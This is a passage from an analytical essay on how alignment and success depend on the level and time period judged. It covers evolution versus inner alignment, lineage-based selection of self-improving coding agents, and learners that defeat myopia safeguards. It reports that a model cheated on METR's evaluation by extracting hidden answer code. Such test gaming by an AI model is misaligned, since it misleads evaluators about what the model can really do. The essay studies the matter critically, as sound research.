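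The fully automated firm seems to be a harder case. It could be aligned under one description and misaligned under another. It may obey market regulations and respond to prices as an economic agent should, and as a maximiser it may do exactly what its stated objective requires. Yet it may also be helping to drive a race between firms that leaves everyone worse off, or be so efficient in the short term that one shock would ruin it.

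All of this can be true at once. It seems contradictory because the firm is called aligned without specifying what it is aligned with. Compliance with the law, pursuit of a stated objective, effects on other people and ability to survive a shock are different things to measure, and calling the firm a market or a single agent doesn't change the evidence about any of them. But the description affects what an investigator is likely to check. For example, someone who models the firm only as a market participant may never ask what happens after a shock.

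### One test with three scores

The result can also depend on a choice unrelated to levels. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks to estimate its time horizon. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

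| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | |

All three figures concern the same model, tasks and attempts, and differ only in the criterion of success. The figure of 11.3 hours comes closest to measuring what the model does within the rules, although it may have been able to solve honestly some of the tasks on which it cheated. In the figure of over 270 hours, getting the result by any means counts as success.

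Discarding the attempts is a way of handling missing data more than a third definition of success, and it works badly here because it leaves no data for several informative long tasks. The first two intervals overlap, so some of the difference between 11.3 and 71 may reflect too little evidence. METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers robust. Even after choosing a criterion, an investigator may be unable to measure the result well.

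### Relative without being arbitrary

Velocity depends on a frame of reference too. A passenger on a train may be at rest relative to her seat while moving at 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track. This doesn't let her choose how fast she is going. Once someone specifies the seat or the track, her speed is a matter of fact, and anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one answer into the other. Some facts, such as whether two trains collide, are the same in every frame.

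This is the best reason not to conclude that a verdict is arbitrary just because it depends on a level. Monday's agent passed its tests, the shop overcharged its customers, and the agent's lineage led the archive a year later. The company can choose which of these results to look at, but the customers were overcharged whichever one it chooses.

The comparison with velocity is imperfect, because physicists have an exact rule for converting between frames. Kerr and Godfrey-Smith provide one for their simple populations. Abel and colleagues have not yet formally defined a frame, so they have no general rule for converting judgements about agency. Two people who describe the automated firm differently may therefore not know whether they disagree until each says exactly what they would measure.

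Physics also doesn't determine which velocity matters. Police measure a car's speed relative to the road because that is what endangers people on it. The car's speed relative to its own seats is zero, but that is irrelevant to a speeding fine. Similarly, the company can have good or bad reasons for judging Monday's agent by one afternoon, by the finished shop or by a year of descendants. Even after measuring all three, it must decide how much weight to give a later gain against the customers' losses. The same weighting problem arises in the argument over whether humans are a success for evolution.

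The company can at least make that decision before it sees the results. If it chose between the afternoon, the shop and the lineage afterwards, it could nearly always find one by which its agent had succeeded. METR's standard method counts cheating as failure, so METR had a rule before anyone knew how much GPT-5.6 Sol's score would depend on it.

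## Whether humans are evolution's success or its failure

Writers on AI alignment have argued most directly about the level and period over which to judge success in a dispute about human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on their genes, and it produced people who understand this and still use contraception. Some writers conclude that a trained AI need not adopt the objective its developers trained it on. Their critics cite the roughly eight billion people now alive as evidence that evolution did not fail.

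### The original argument

The criterion is usually inclusive genetic fitness. An animal passes on its genes through its own young and through relatives who carry copies of the same genes. Inclusive fitness adds the two together and gives close relatives more weight. A child shares half of its mother's genes by descent and a niece shares a quarter of her aunt's, so a woman whose help lets her sister raise two extra children gains as much inclusive fitness as she would from one more child of her own.

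The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky uses taste as an example in *Adaptation-Executers, not Fitness-Maximizers*. A liking for sugar suited ancestors who risked starving and ate apples and roast rabbit. People today have the same liking in a world of cheap chocolate, and they don't choose their food by working out its effect on their descendants. Hubinger and colleagues describe evolution as the base optimiser and the human brain as the mesa-optimiser, or inner optimiser. People mostly don't care how common their gene variants are, and a decision not to have children may score very badly on evolution's criterion. They say in a footnote that the analogy would not survive intense scrutiny and is mainly an illustration.

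In 2022 Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares drew a stronger conclusion, in passages that Steven Byrnes quotes in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025). They argued that training can correct a false belief because it leads to failed predictions, but nothing similar corrects a goal that agrees with the training objective in every case tested and departs from it elsewhere. An AI's abilities could therefore improve suddenly while its good behaviour failed to carry over to new situations, which Soares calls the sharp left turn.

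In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Soares (2022) argues that people regularly trade fitness against other things they value. He separates this modest claim from a strong one, that if an AI valued goodness only in the way people value fitness, the future would not be particularly good. To support the modest claim, he asks whether you would let someone replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with mechanical reasoning that served your fitness better, and whether you would stop loving your children if they exchanged their genomes for silicon.

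Answers to such questions are weaker evidence than behaviour, because even someone bent on having descendants might think it wise to say no. Donating sperm is easy and could give a man dozens of children, yet few men are keen to do it. Byrnes remarks that if people explicitly wanted fitness, they would bid their life savings for the chance to donate.

### Counting people

Jacob Cannell (2023), in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, accepts that most individuals don't pursue fitness single-mindedly but thinks this is irrelevant. In most species many individuals have no offspring, and selection works through those failures, so he judges the outcome by the species. He estimates that humans score more than ten thousand times as high on fitness as a typical great ape species, and concludes that the growth of human intelligence was a triumph by evolution's standard.

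He also says that if intelligence tended to turn a species away from reproduction, which would count as failure, archaeologists might have found the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders stopped reproducing as they became more intelligent. They have found none. But a reader of his post pointed out that the lack of ruins could also mean that intelligence of our kind is rare, or that it usually leads a species beyond biology before the species dies out. We cannot tell which explanation is right from one surviving species, especially since we could not have asked the question if our species had died out.

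How humans rank depends on what is counted. By number of individuals, they are far behind *Pelagibacter*, an ocean bacterium with roughly $10^{28}$ cells. By mass, plants come first, and most of their mass is in trees. By the energy that flows through living things, algae and grasses rank above any large animal. Humans might come first by the energy a species controls, including its power stations, but that measure is a poor guide to what natural selection favours.

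Cattle outweigh humans in total biomass because people breed them. A cow's desires have almost nothing to do with how many cattle there are, so a large population is little evidence of what its members want. The same caution applies to humans. In *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023), a published dialogue with Cannell, the pseudonymous writer TekhneMakre argues that people develop technology for their own reasons, that technology brings power, and that more copies of human DNA are, for now, a side effect.

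Cannell objects that saying "for now" assumes a future that hasn't happened. He also thinks some people do pursue fitness, such as noblemen obsessed with their bloodlines and men who go to great lengths to donate sperm. TekhneMakre accepts a few of these cases, including a doctor who committed crimes to father his patients' children, but considers them very rare.

### Shares and totals

TekhneMakre's main objection is that selection promotes genes that increase their share of the gene pool, regardless of the effect on the pool's total size. In the example, carriers of gene A reproduce slightly more than others, but each copy of A makes the whole species reproduce slightly less. Gene B has the opposite effects.

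Suppose the species is asexual and let $x$ be the share of individuals with gene A. A carrier leaves $1.2 - 0.4x$ offspring and a non-carrier leaves $1.1 - 0.4x$. Carriers always leave 0.1 more, so $x$ keeps rising. The population grows while $x$ is below a third and then shrinks. Once nearly everyone carries A, each individual leaves about 0.8 offspring, so the population falls by about a fifth every generation. Gene B would disappear from the same population even though it would have made the species more numerous.

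TekhneMakre allows that selection comes closer to favouring larger totals while a species has room to grow. That concedes too much, because in the example, carriers of A outbreed the others by the same margin whether the population is growing or shrinking. Population structure could keep B from being outbred. Among the twenty software agents, for example, cooperators gained as long as enough of the variation lay between groups.

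Gene drives, which are inherited by more than the usual half of their carriers' offspring, are a more extreme case. Suppose that in a stable population the average animal has two young, so an ordinary gene copy leaves one copy of itself. A drive cuts its carrier's young to 1.4 but is inherited by all of them, so while it is rare it leaves 1.4 copies and spreads. Once every animal carries it, each has only 1.4 young, and the population shrinks unless the survivors can breed faster. At first, the drive leaves more copies than competing genes in the same generation that its carriers have fewer young than other animals. This conflict therefore doesn't come from comparing different periods, which was Bourrat's objection to many other cases.

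A commenter on Cannell's post replies that share cannot be the right measure of success. A gene that cut a species from a million members to ten, and was present in all ten, would get a perfect score. If the species then died out, the gene would have no share at all. Cannell himself argues that selection among larger units works against genes like A, and he cites the defences that organisms have against viruses and other DNA that copies itself at their expense. But these defences can spread within one species, without selection among species, because other genes in the same body do better if they suppress a gene drive.

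The example of the species cut to ten members shows that a gene's share is a poor measure of success, though it is still the right quantity for predicting which genes spread. TekhneMakre adds that nearly all of the design of human brains came from selection of genes within a species, and Cannell offers no evidence against this. He compares evolution to a company that pursues profit even though its innovations come from internal competition. The comparison supports his argument only if competition within a species favours what is good for the species, and the example of gene A shows that it need not.

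A variant's share also depends on the population in which it is measured. A gene variant that every human has carried since before farming began has kept a 100% share among humans, however many people there were, but it now makes up a much larger part of all mammal DNA than it did then. In a sexual species, selection acts on a variant's share relative to its rivals in the same gene pool, so the size of the pool does not affect the comparison. Byrnes credits Kaj Sotala with a related point, that the average fitness of a species is fixed by definition if fitness is relative. Asking whether humans as a whole have high relative fitness therefore makes sense only in comparison with something outside the species.

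### Whether fitness was ever the target

Kaj Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, rejects the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness. He imagines breeding moths for a light colour. Of 100 moths, 36 have two copies of a "light" gene variant, 48 have one and 16 have none. He breeds all of the moths with two copies, three quarters of those with one and half of those with none, and each chosen moth contributes 100 sex cells to the next generation. The original 120 light copies leave 5,400 copies, or 45 each, and the original 80 dark copies leave 2,600, or 32.5 each. The light variant's share rises from 0.6 to 0.675.

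The breeder was selecting for lightness, and the figures of 45 and 32.5 measure how strongly he favoured it. It would be strange to call them his aim. Sotala says the arithmetic is the same if birds do the choosing. English peppered moths were mostly light until soot blackened the cities, then dark moths became common, and light ones returned when the air cleared. On his account, evolution selected for light moths, then dark ones, then light ones again, with no single target behind the changes. An older paper, *Concepts of fitness and selection*, reaches a similar view of fitness in general. It compares four definitions of fitness and argues that each can be understood as a measure of the intensity of selection, so the basic theory of evolution can be stated without mentioning fitness.

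Sotala is right that fitness is not a further trait alongside colour, but his breeder differs from the birds because he chooses a colour first, and reproductive success follows from his choice. In the wild nobody chooses a colour, and whichever one helps moths survive and reproduce in the local conditions becomes more common. Selection favoured dark moths only in the sooty years, but in both the sooty and the clean years it favoured moths that left more surviving descendants. That makes it reasonable to call reproductive success the selection criterion, as long as nobody takes this to mean that evolution steadily raises it. In Sotala's example, bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. Once every plant is a tree, all of them use energy to grow trunks and produce less fruit than the bushes did, much as gene A leaves everyone worse off.

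Sotala also disputes the part of the argument about contraception. People limited the size of their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by infanticide or neglect. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have smaller families than farmers, who can put children to work. Sotala concludes that selection gave people several desires, including for sex and for children, and a way of weighing them that responds to circumstances. Modern people may be weighing them as foragers did.

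This explains why birth rates vary, but it doesn't show that nothing has changed. Foragers must have replaced themselves on average over the long run, or their way of life would have ended. Byrnes notes that most countries are now well below the replacement rate of about 2.1 births per woman. People can have the same desires foragers had and still not have enough children to replace themselves.

Sotala thinks the history gives weak evidence for optimism about AI, because humans kept the desires that selection gave them and developers can train an AI on one constant criterion instead of a changing mixture. This would be reassuring if developers could be sure which desire the training had produced, but the red-seeking agent in the mazes also kept the desire that training gave it.

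### Verdicts by unit and period

The table shows whether each unit succeeded over each period. Here, a gene's success is its frequency among humans, an individual's is their inclusive fitness, and the species' is the number of people.

| Unit | One generation | Since agriculture | Far future |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gene | Variants that go with larger families gain share and their rivals lose it | Some variants spread and others vanished; those already universal stayed at 100% | Unknown, and undefined if people give up DNA |
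| Individual | Most people have fewer descendants than they could | Some farmers of that time have vast numbers of descendants and others have none | Lines that want many children may come to dominate |
| Species | Numbers are still rising, though births are below replacement in most countries | Success, from perhaps a few million people to about eight billion | Unknown; extinction would be failure, and computer copies of people might or might not count |

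Much of the disagreement disappears once each side specifies the level and time period it is judging. Cannell is judging the species since agriculture, while TekhneMakre is judging individuals alive today, who could easily have more descendants than they do. Both can be right, and in their dialogue each accepts most of what the other says about the level and period the other has in mind.

They still disagree about the far future, partly over what will happen and partly over what counts as evidence. Cannell won't count predictions as evidence, while TekhneMakre says that people's present wishes, including a wish to move beyond DNA, are evidence about their goals today. *Some humans are fitness maximizers*, a reply to Soares, raises the possibility that selection will eventually produce people who do aim at fitness. Groups that want large families are already growing faster than others. Whether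 they prevail depends on whether their children keep wanting large families, and culture can change that in a generation or two.

Better forecasts would not settle the whole question, because the answer also depends on what evolution is taken to reward. In a comment on Cannell's post, Byrnes points out that the history of life so far is what one would expect whether evolution rewards copies of DNA molecules or copies of the same information in any form, including accurate simulations. If people one day move their minds into computers, that outcome would score zero on the first measure and might score very high on the second.

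A second disagreement is about which cell resembles the development of AI. Cannell compares the human species to a large population of AI systems, which might serve people well on average even if most of its members did not. He admits that the comparison fails if one system suddenly takes over the world, which would be like giving one medieval person overwhelming magical powers. He gives the resulting world a 50% to 90% chance of still scoring reasonably well on fitness, and says that similar odds for an AI would mean a high risk of disaster. In *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, Quintin Pope doubts that the comparison with evolution works at all, arguing that the sudden growth of human abilities had causes specific to evolution. In Byrnes's summary of the argument, early humans began to pass on ideas far more quickly than other animals, and language models already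 learn from the ideas humans have accumulated. Byrnes replies that progress also requires judging which ideas are good and building on them, and that AI could still make a large jump in that ability.

The original argument doesn't depend on any cell in the table, because the cells record results and the argument is about what people want. It requires only that a process selected for one thing and produced a mind that wants another. A commenter on the dialogue objects that genes have made a great many copies of themselves without having to give people that goal. This is true, but it concedes the modest claim that what people want differs from what evolution selected for.

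Cannell's evidence does bear on the strong claim, because it shows that a mismatch in goals need not lead to disaster, at least over ten thousand years. Byrnes thinks nobody can say how likely disaster is without knowing the learning algorithm. He estimates about a 50% chance that the kind of AI he expects developers to build will fail catastrophically to achieve its training objective, if they make no particular effort to prevent it. He doesn't base this figure on evolution, which he considers too different from that kind of training to be useful evidence.

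### A criterion without an author

During the dialogue, TekhneMakre came to think that "misaligned" was the wrong word for humans' relationship to evolution. Evolution doesn't plan ahead or prefer one distant future to another, so it has no goals for humans to act against. TekhneMakre calls humans "selection-misaligned", meaning that a process selected them for one thing and they try to achieve another. An agent is "values-misaligned" if it acts against the goals of the agent that made it. Only the first term fits humans, while an AI could be misaligned with its developers in both senses.

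Cannell answers that evolutionary algorithms plainly optimise for something, and that a fitness function is one of their settings. But a programmer chooses the fitness function in those algorithms. Soares also accepts that evolution cannot want anything, but he does not find this reassuring. He thinks a powerful AI might regard human wishes as too incoherent to be clear goals, and might not care about them even if they were clear.

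Human evolution can illustrate a failure of inner alignment but not of outer alignment, because natural selection has no designer whose intentions its criterion could fail to capture. Byrnes supplies one by inventing Ev, a demigod who designs humans 100,000 years ago to have high fitness and returns today. She is surprised to find people taking drugs to suppress the hunger she gave them and exploring video games instead of the land around them. But Byrnes calls it a stupid question whether she would mind people replacing their DNA with some other molecule, because she is fictional and readers can give her any purpose they like. The developers who write a training loss do have purposes, and other people can ask them what those purposes were, although the developers may never have considered a case like the new molecule.

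## Whether short-term success predicts long-term success in nested learning systems

Researchers who breed coding agents write down the selection criterion and keep every ancestor. They can therefore look up what was selected for and rerun evolution from the same starting point, which nobody can do for human evolution. Their records also let us check whether an agent that does well now tends to have descendants that do well later.

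### A tree of coding agents

*Huxley-Gödel Machine* (Wang, Piękos and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of breeding self-modifying coding agents. All three start from one agent and grow a tree of versions. An agent makes a child by rewriting the program around its language model, while the model stays the same. When the budget runs out, each method returns one agent, and only that agent's score on a set of programming tasks counts.

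The three methods differ in how they choose which agent to modify next and how they test the results. *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026) describes the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) as the first coding agent to edit its own full code base. SICA always modifies the best scorer so far, then tests the new agent on every task. The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) favours parents with high scores and few children, and gives a child more tests if the early ones go well. The Huxley-Gödel Machine (HGM), which Wang and colleagues built, picks parents by the results of their whole lineage. It separately chooses which agent to test, one task at a time, so it can stop testing a child that keeps failing.

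SICA and DGM treat a high score as a sign that an agent will have good descendants. Wang and colleagues doubt this, because an agent might score well and have children that never improve on it, while a lower-scoring agent might be better at rewriting code. They call this gap between an agent's score and its ability to produce better descendants the metaproductivity-performance mismatch.

### The value of a lineage

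A clade is an ancestor together with all its descendants. The clade metaproductivity (CMP) of an agent is the expected score of the best agent in its clade when the search ends:

$$\mathrm{CMP}_\pi(\mathcal{T},a)=\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{T}_B\sim p_\pi(\cdot\mid\mathcal{T},a)}\Big[\max_{a'\in C(\mathcal{T}_B,a)}U(a')\Big].$$

Here $\mathcal{T}$ is the current tree, $a$ is the agent to modify next, and $\pi$ is the search policy, the rule for choosing which agents to modify and test after that. $\mathcal{T}_B$ is the final tree, $C$ is the clade, and $U(a')$ is the share of tasks that agent $a'$ solves. The formula assumes that the system can identify the best agent when it has to return one. Wang and colleagues also define global metaproductivity, which uses the best agent in the whole tree instead of the best in the clade.

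Suppose a tree contains two agents. Agent A solves 50% of the tasks, and so do all its children. Agent B solves 45%, and each of its children has a one-in-four chance of solving 60% and otherwise solves 40%. Nobody modifies the children. The table gives the expected best score, in percent.

| Times the chosen agent is modified | A's clade | B's clade | Whole tree, modifying A | Whole tree, modifying B |
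|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| 4 | 50.0 | 55.3 | 50.0 | 56.8 |

After one modification, B's clade has a 25% chance of containing an agent that scores 60%. Otherwise its best member is B itself, at 45%, so the clade's best score averages 48.8%. The whole tree does better because A is still available if B's child turns out badly.

Comparing an agent's score today with its clade's best score at the end changes both the unit and the horizon, as in the shop example. The table shows the effect of changing each one separately. B overtakes A if we keep comparing clades and only increase the number of modifications, and also if we stay at one modification and only change the unit from the clade to the whole tree.

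CMP also depends on the search policy, much as an animal's fitness depends on its environment. With four modifications left, a policy that tries B once and then returns to A leaves B's clade at 48.8%, while a policy that keeps modifying B raises it to 55.3%, even though B's code is the same in both cases.

### What the theorem proves

The Gödel Machine is a design that Jürgen Schmidhuber, one of the HGM researchers, published in 2003. It is a program that rewrites itself only after finding a formal proof that the change will raise its expected utility. Such proofs are usually out of reach in practice. Wang and colleagues prove that anyone who knew the exact CMP of each agent could reproduce the Gödel Machine's choices in their setting, on four assumptions:

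- Only the final agent's score counts.
- An agent's expected result on a task does not depend on when it attempts the task or on what happened before.
- Searching for proofs uses none of the budget.
- Each self-modification uses exactly one unit of a known budget.

The proof uses a version of the Gödel Machine that receives a parent, its child and the remaining budget. It keeps one of the two and makes a new child from it. Since the machine can't go back to a discarded agent, every agent it could still return belongs to the clade of the one it keeps. The value of that clade is therefore the expected payoff from keeping that agent, so the best choice is the agent whose clade has the higher value.

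HGM, however, keeps the whole tree. With one modification left in the example, a machine that had to discard either A or B should keep A, because 50% is more than 48.8%. A system that keeps both should modify B, because it can still return A if the attempt fails. Choosing by CMP gives A in both cases, which is wrong for the second system. The theorem holds for the machine it describes, but it doesn't show that CMP is the best guide for a search that keeps an archive. Wang and colleagues recognise that the goal of the whole search corresponds to global metaproductivity, but they use CMP because the global measure is hard to estimate.

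The difference between the two measures matters more in *Mendel Gödel Machine*, a later system that keeps HGM's method of choosing parents but also lets an agent learn from another lineage. The agent studies how an agent from that lineage handled the same task, then rewrites its own code. The resulting child belongs to the rewriting agent's lineage, so it doesn't count toward the CMP of the lineage that supplied the example. An agent that mainly helped other lineages improve could therefore have a low CMP despite a high global value.

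### Estimating a lineage's value during the search

HGM has to estimate CMP from the tests it has already run. It pools the results of every agent in the clade:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CMP}}(a)=\frac{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)}{n^C_{\text{success}}(a)+n^C_{\text{failure}}(a)}.$$

The two counts are the numbers of tests that the clade's members have passed and failed. For example, if an agent passed 8 of 10 tests and its two children passed 4 and 3 of 10, its estimate is 15/30, or 0.5. If another agent passed 5 of 10 and its children passed 7 and 6, its estimate is 18/30, or 0.6. SICA would modify the agent that passed 8 tests, while HGM would probably modify the agent that passed 5 or its better child.

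HGM chooses which agent to modify partly at random, using Thompson sampling. For each agent, it draws a number from a probability distribution around that agent's estimate, and it modifies the agent with the highest draw. The distribution is wide when there are few results, which gives little-tested lineages a chance, and it narrows as the budget runs out.

The estimate is an average, whereas CMP concerns the best member, so the estimate underrates a clade with one excellent agent and many poor ones. HGM reduces this problem by testing strong agents more often, which gives them more weight in the average. The estimate also differs from CMP in using only past results. An agent with no children has only its own results, so HGM has no more evidence about a new agent's future than SICA does.

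### How well the scores predicted descendants' success

Wang and colleagues tested the three methods on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the software issues used for DGM, and on Polyglot, a set of exercises in several programming languages. After each search, they compared a prediction for each agent with the best score among its descendants. For SICA and DGM, the prediction was the agent's own score. For HGM, it was the pooled score of the agent's clade, excluding the agent itself and the branch containing its best descendant, so that the best descendant's results weren't part of the prediction.

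| | SICA | DGM | HGM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted correlation, SWE-bench subset | 0.444 | 0.285 | 0.778 |
| Unweighted correlation, SWE-bench subset | 0.444 | 0.406 | 0.512 |
| Weighted correlation, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.383 | 0.626 |
| Unweighted correlation, Polyglot | 0.274 | 0.357 | 0.873 |
| Final score, SWE-bench subset (start 40%) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% |
| Final score, Polyglot (start 20.3%) | 25.4% | 27.1% | 30.5% |

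A correlation of 1 means perfect prediction along a straight line, and 0 means no linear relationship. The weighted figures count predictions based on more tests more heavily. Every correlation is positive, so an agent's own score gave some information about its descendants. The lineage estimate has the highest correlation in every row, but on the SWE-bench subset its lead over SICA falls from 0.33 to 0.07 without the weighting.

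The correlations also come from different trees. SICA and DGM both use an agent's own score as the prediction, yet their correlations differ, so the researchers must have calculated them on different sets of agents. Testing both kinds of prediction on the same tree would be fairer.

Some of the trees were very small. Each method had a budget of 800 tests, but SICA could make no further modifications after 360 tests on the SWE-bench subset because its queries became too long for the language model, as Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2025) noted in the preprint. Since SICA tests each agent on all 60 tasks, its correlation of 0.444 is based on about six agents. DGM could fully test about 13 agents within its budget, or include more if some dropped out early, while HGM's rule for adding agents allows about 55. Even those 55 aren't independent observations, because a parent and a grandparent often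 have the same best descendant.

On the 60-task SWE-bench subset, HGM finished with 34 tasks solved, DGM with 32 and SICA with 30, up from 24 at the start. Wang and colleagues report one result for each method and no error bars. If the tasks were a random sample, each score would have a standard error of about 6 percentage points, more than the gap between neighbouring methods. HGM also allocates tests differently from DGM, so even a large lead would not show that the lineage estimate was responsible.

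A larger trial gives better evidence that HGM produces real improvement. On all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, with 8,000 tests, HGM raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. The final agent then solved 40.1% of 207 tasks from a related benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 34.8% for its first ancestor. But the trial did not include SICA or DGM.

### A poor forecast or a poor measurement

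A weak correlation between an agent's score and its descendants' success could have two causes. Solving programming tasks may be a different skill from improving an agent, as Wang and colleagues believe, or the score may be too noisy to measure even the agent's present ability. Pooling results across a lineage reduces noise, so it could improve predictions of descendants' success even if the two skills were the same.

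The simulation in *Mendel Gödel Machine* shows how this could happen. Each simulated agent has $L$ components, of which $d$ are faulty, and passes a task only if none of the $k$ components needed for the task is faulty. Its chance of passing is about $((L-d)/L)^k$. With 100 components and four needed for each task, an agent with 20 faults passes about 41% of tasks and one with 10 faults passes about 66%. The agent with fewer faults is also closer to having none. Ranking these agents by true score therefore gives the same order as ranking them by potential, and lineage information can help only by improving the estimate of how many faults each agent has.

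The noise can be serious in tests of real agents. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, point out that HGM tests different agents on different random tasks, so an agent can look strong because it got easy ones. Wang and colleagues found a related bias when they ran tests in parallel. Easy tasks finish first, so many agents passed their first ten tests, and it took 50 tests for the bias to almost disappear.

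The system that Fu and colleagues built, SIFT, tests agents on a fixed set of tasks and also has a language model judge their code. The judge compares two agents at a time, and SIFT combines its decisions into a ranking that helps to choose parents. On TerminalBench, a benchmark of long tasks carried out in a command-line terminal, they then tested selected agents three times on all 89 tasks:

| Agent | Score during search | Average on the full benchmark |
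|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest scorer in the search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 25.0 of 89 |
| Agent the judge ranked first | 18 of 50 | 32.7 of 89 |
| Highest scorer in a search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |

In the search with a judge, the agent with the highest search score did no better than the starting agent on the full benchmark. Its main addition was a checking step that was off by default, as the judge had noticed in the code. The search score failed to predict how the same agent would do on more tasks, so neither descendants nor a longer horizon can explain the failure. Fu and colleagues ran only one search in each condition, and the result may not hold for other benchmarks.

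They also describe a case that fits the mismatch better. In one Polyglot search, the judge gave its highest rating to an agent that had scored lower than several others, and a child of that agent later reached 42%, the highest score in the search. A single case can't show how often this happens. With the same coding model that Wang and colleagues used, SIFT's final agents scored 31.1% and 32.0% on Polyglot with two different judges, close to HGM's 30.5%. Reading an agent's code therefore seems about as good a guide as following its descendants, at least on this benchmark.

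### Who chose the final measure

CMP has a definite value only because the researchers chose a final score, a budget and an end to the search. If they replaced the tasks halfway through, the same agent would have a different CMP. Like long-run fitness, CMP leaves out any harm done along the way. The final score also combines different abilities. Fu and colleagues note that a change could make an agent better at long debugging tasks but worse at simple repairs, which a single ranking would hide.

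Once the researchers have made these choices, the results fit the one-process view. Each clade has one long-run value, which depends entirely on its members' scores, and comparing clades at the same end point meets Bourrat's requirement of equal periods. But the agents' code does not determine the choices. Researchers can count the clade or the whole tree, and can end the search after one modification or four. This supports the modest form of the question-relative view, because each question has a definite answer but the answers can differ.

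### Rewards that differ from the designer's measure

Earlier researchers had separated the score that guides a learner from the measure they used to judge the learner. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its total reward, but the theory does not specify where that reward comes from, as Singh, Lewis and Barto point out in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* In animals, the reward evolved, and its link with reproduction can be indirect. Hungry rats will sometimes explore an unfamiliar space instead of eating, and monkeys will work on mechanical puzzles for hours with no reward other than the puzzles themselves.

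In 2010 Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, turned this into a design method. A fitness function $F$ scores an agent's whole life, while a reward function $r$ guides its learning during that life. The designer searches for the reward function that gives the highest average fitness across a range of environments:

$$r^*=\arg\max_{r}\;\mathbb{E}_{E\sim P}\,[F(h)],$$

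where $E$ is an environment drawn from the distribution $P$, and $h$ is the history of an agent that learns in it with reward $r$.

An agent can achieve higher fitness when it is rewarded for something besides fitness. Suppose a robot's fitness is the amount of food it collects, and it always chooses whatever brings the most reward today. Each day it can pick one unit of food from a bush or practise opening a box. Practice brings no food, but after ten days of it the robot can get three units a day from the box. If food is the only reward, the robot never practises and collects 100 units in 100 days. If the designer adds a reward of 1.5 for each day of practice, the robot practises for ten days, then switches to the box and collects 270 units. If the robot lived for only 12 days, the same bonus would reduce its food from 12 units to 6.

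The best reward here depends on the robot's limits and on how long it operates. A robot that could plan over its whole operating time would not need the bonus.

In Singh and colleagues' two computer experiments, the best rewards encouraged some behaviour that served fitness directly and some that served it only indirectly. They conclude that the two kinds of motivation differ only in how directly they connect with fitness, with no sharp line between them. This favours the one-process view. An agent can have its own reward without a second fitness, because the designer judges the reward by how much fitness it produces.

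Jaderberg and colleagues (2018), in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, used a similar arrangement in the video game Quake III Arena. Their agents played Capture the Flag, receiving only the screen image and game points. A win comes late in a game, so it is hard to tell which actions helped. To address this, each agent learned an internal reward. An inner loop trained the agents on these rewards by reinforcement learning, and a slower outer loop selected agents based on whether they won. In a tournament, the trained agents won more often than strong human players, both as teammates and as opponents.

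This design also puts one measure, winning, above the internal rewards. The tournament results show that the whole system worked, but the win rate alone doesn't measure how much the internal rewards contributed.

### An outer loop that defeats short-sighted learning

The outer loop can also encourage a learner to use strategies that its designers want it to ignore. For example, a news recommender meant to predict which articles people will click could improve its score by changing their interests to make their clicks easier to predict. One apparent safeguard is to train it only on the accuracy of its current prediction, so it gains nothing from later changes in its readers.

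Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, tested whether this safeguard survives an outer loop. In their main test, an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its rewards are:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating always lowers the current round's reward by 0.5 and raises the next round's by 1. An agent that always defects gets −0.5 a round, while one that always cooperates gets 0. Only the current reward counts for the inner learner, so it should defect. The researchers counted it as a failure if the learner mostly cooperated.

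The outer loop was population-based training, which at regular intervals replaces the worst fifth of the learners with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes the learners' settings. It copies what the learners have learned as well as their settings, so Frank's two-level account of learning applies to it. The learners almost never ended up cooperating without the outer loop, but often did with it if the population was large. Shorter intervals and larger populations made cooperation more common.

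One reason is that the outer loop can reward effects that take several rounds to appear. But cooperation also emerged when the interval was a single round. Krueger and colleagues attribute this to a correlation between an agent's present and past behaviour. An agent that usually cooperates probably cooperated last time, so it tends to receive a reward of 0, while a regular defector tends to receive −0.5. The outer loop then copies the cooperator even though it compares only one round's rewards.

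They tested the two explanations separately. A different outer loop, which added up rewards over the interval, produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one round. They also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action from experience, with no outer loop and no weight on future rewards. It still cooperated about 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Removing the weight on future rewards was therefore not enough to make a learner behave short-sightedly, even without an outer loop.

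In a second test, the learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best prediction for each was zero. But if it predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other became easier to predict in the next round. Ordinary training passed this test too, and population-based training again often failed.

Krueger and colleagues then moved the learners between copies of the environment after each round, so the benefit of cooperating went to the next learner to arrive instead of the one that had cooperated. Random regrouping undermined cooperation among the twenty software agents in a similar way. Swapping reduced failures in both tests to nearly the level without an outer loop, although learners in a population of ten with one-round intervals still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

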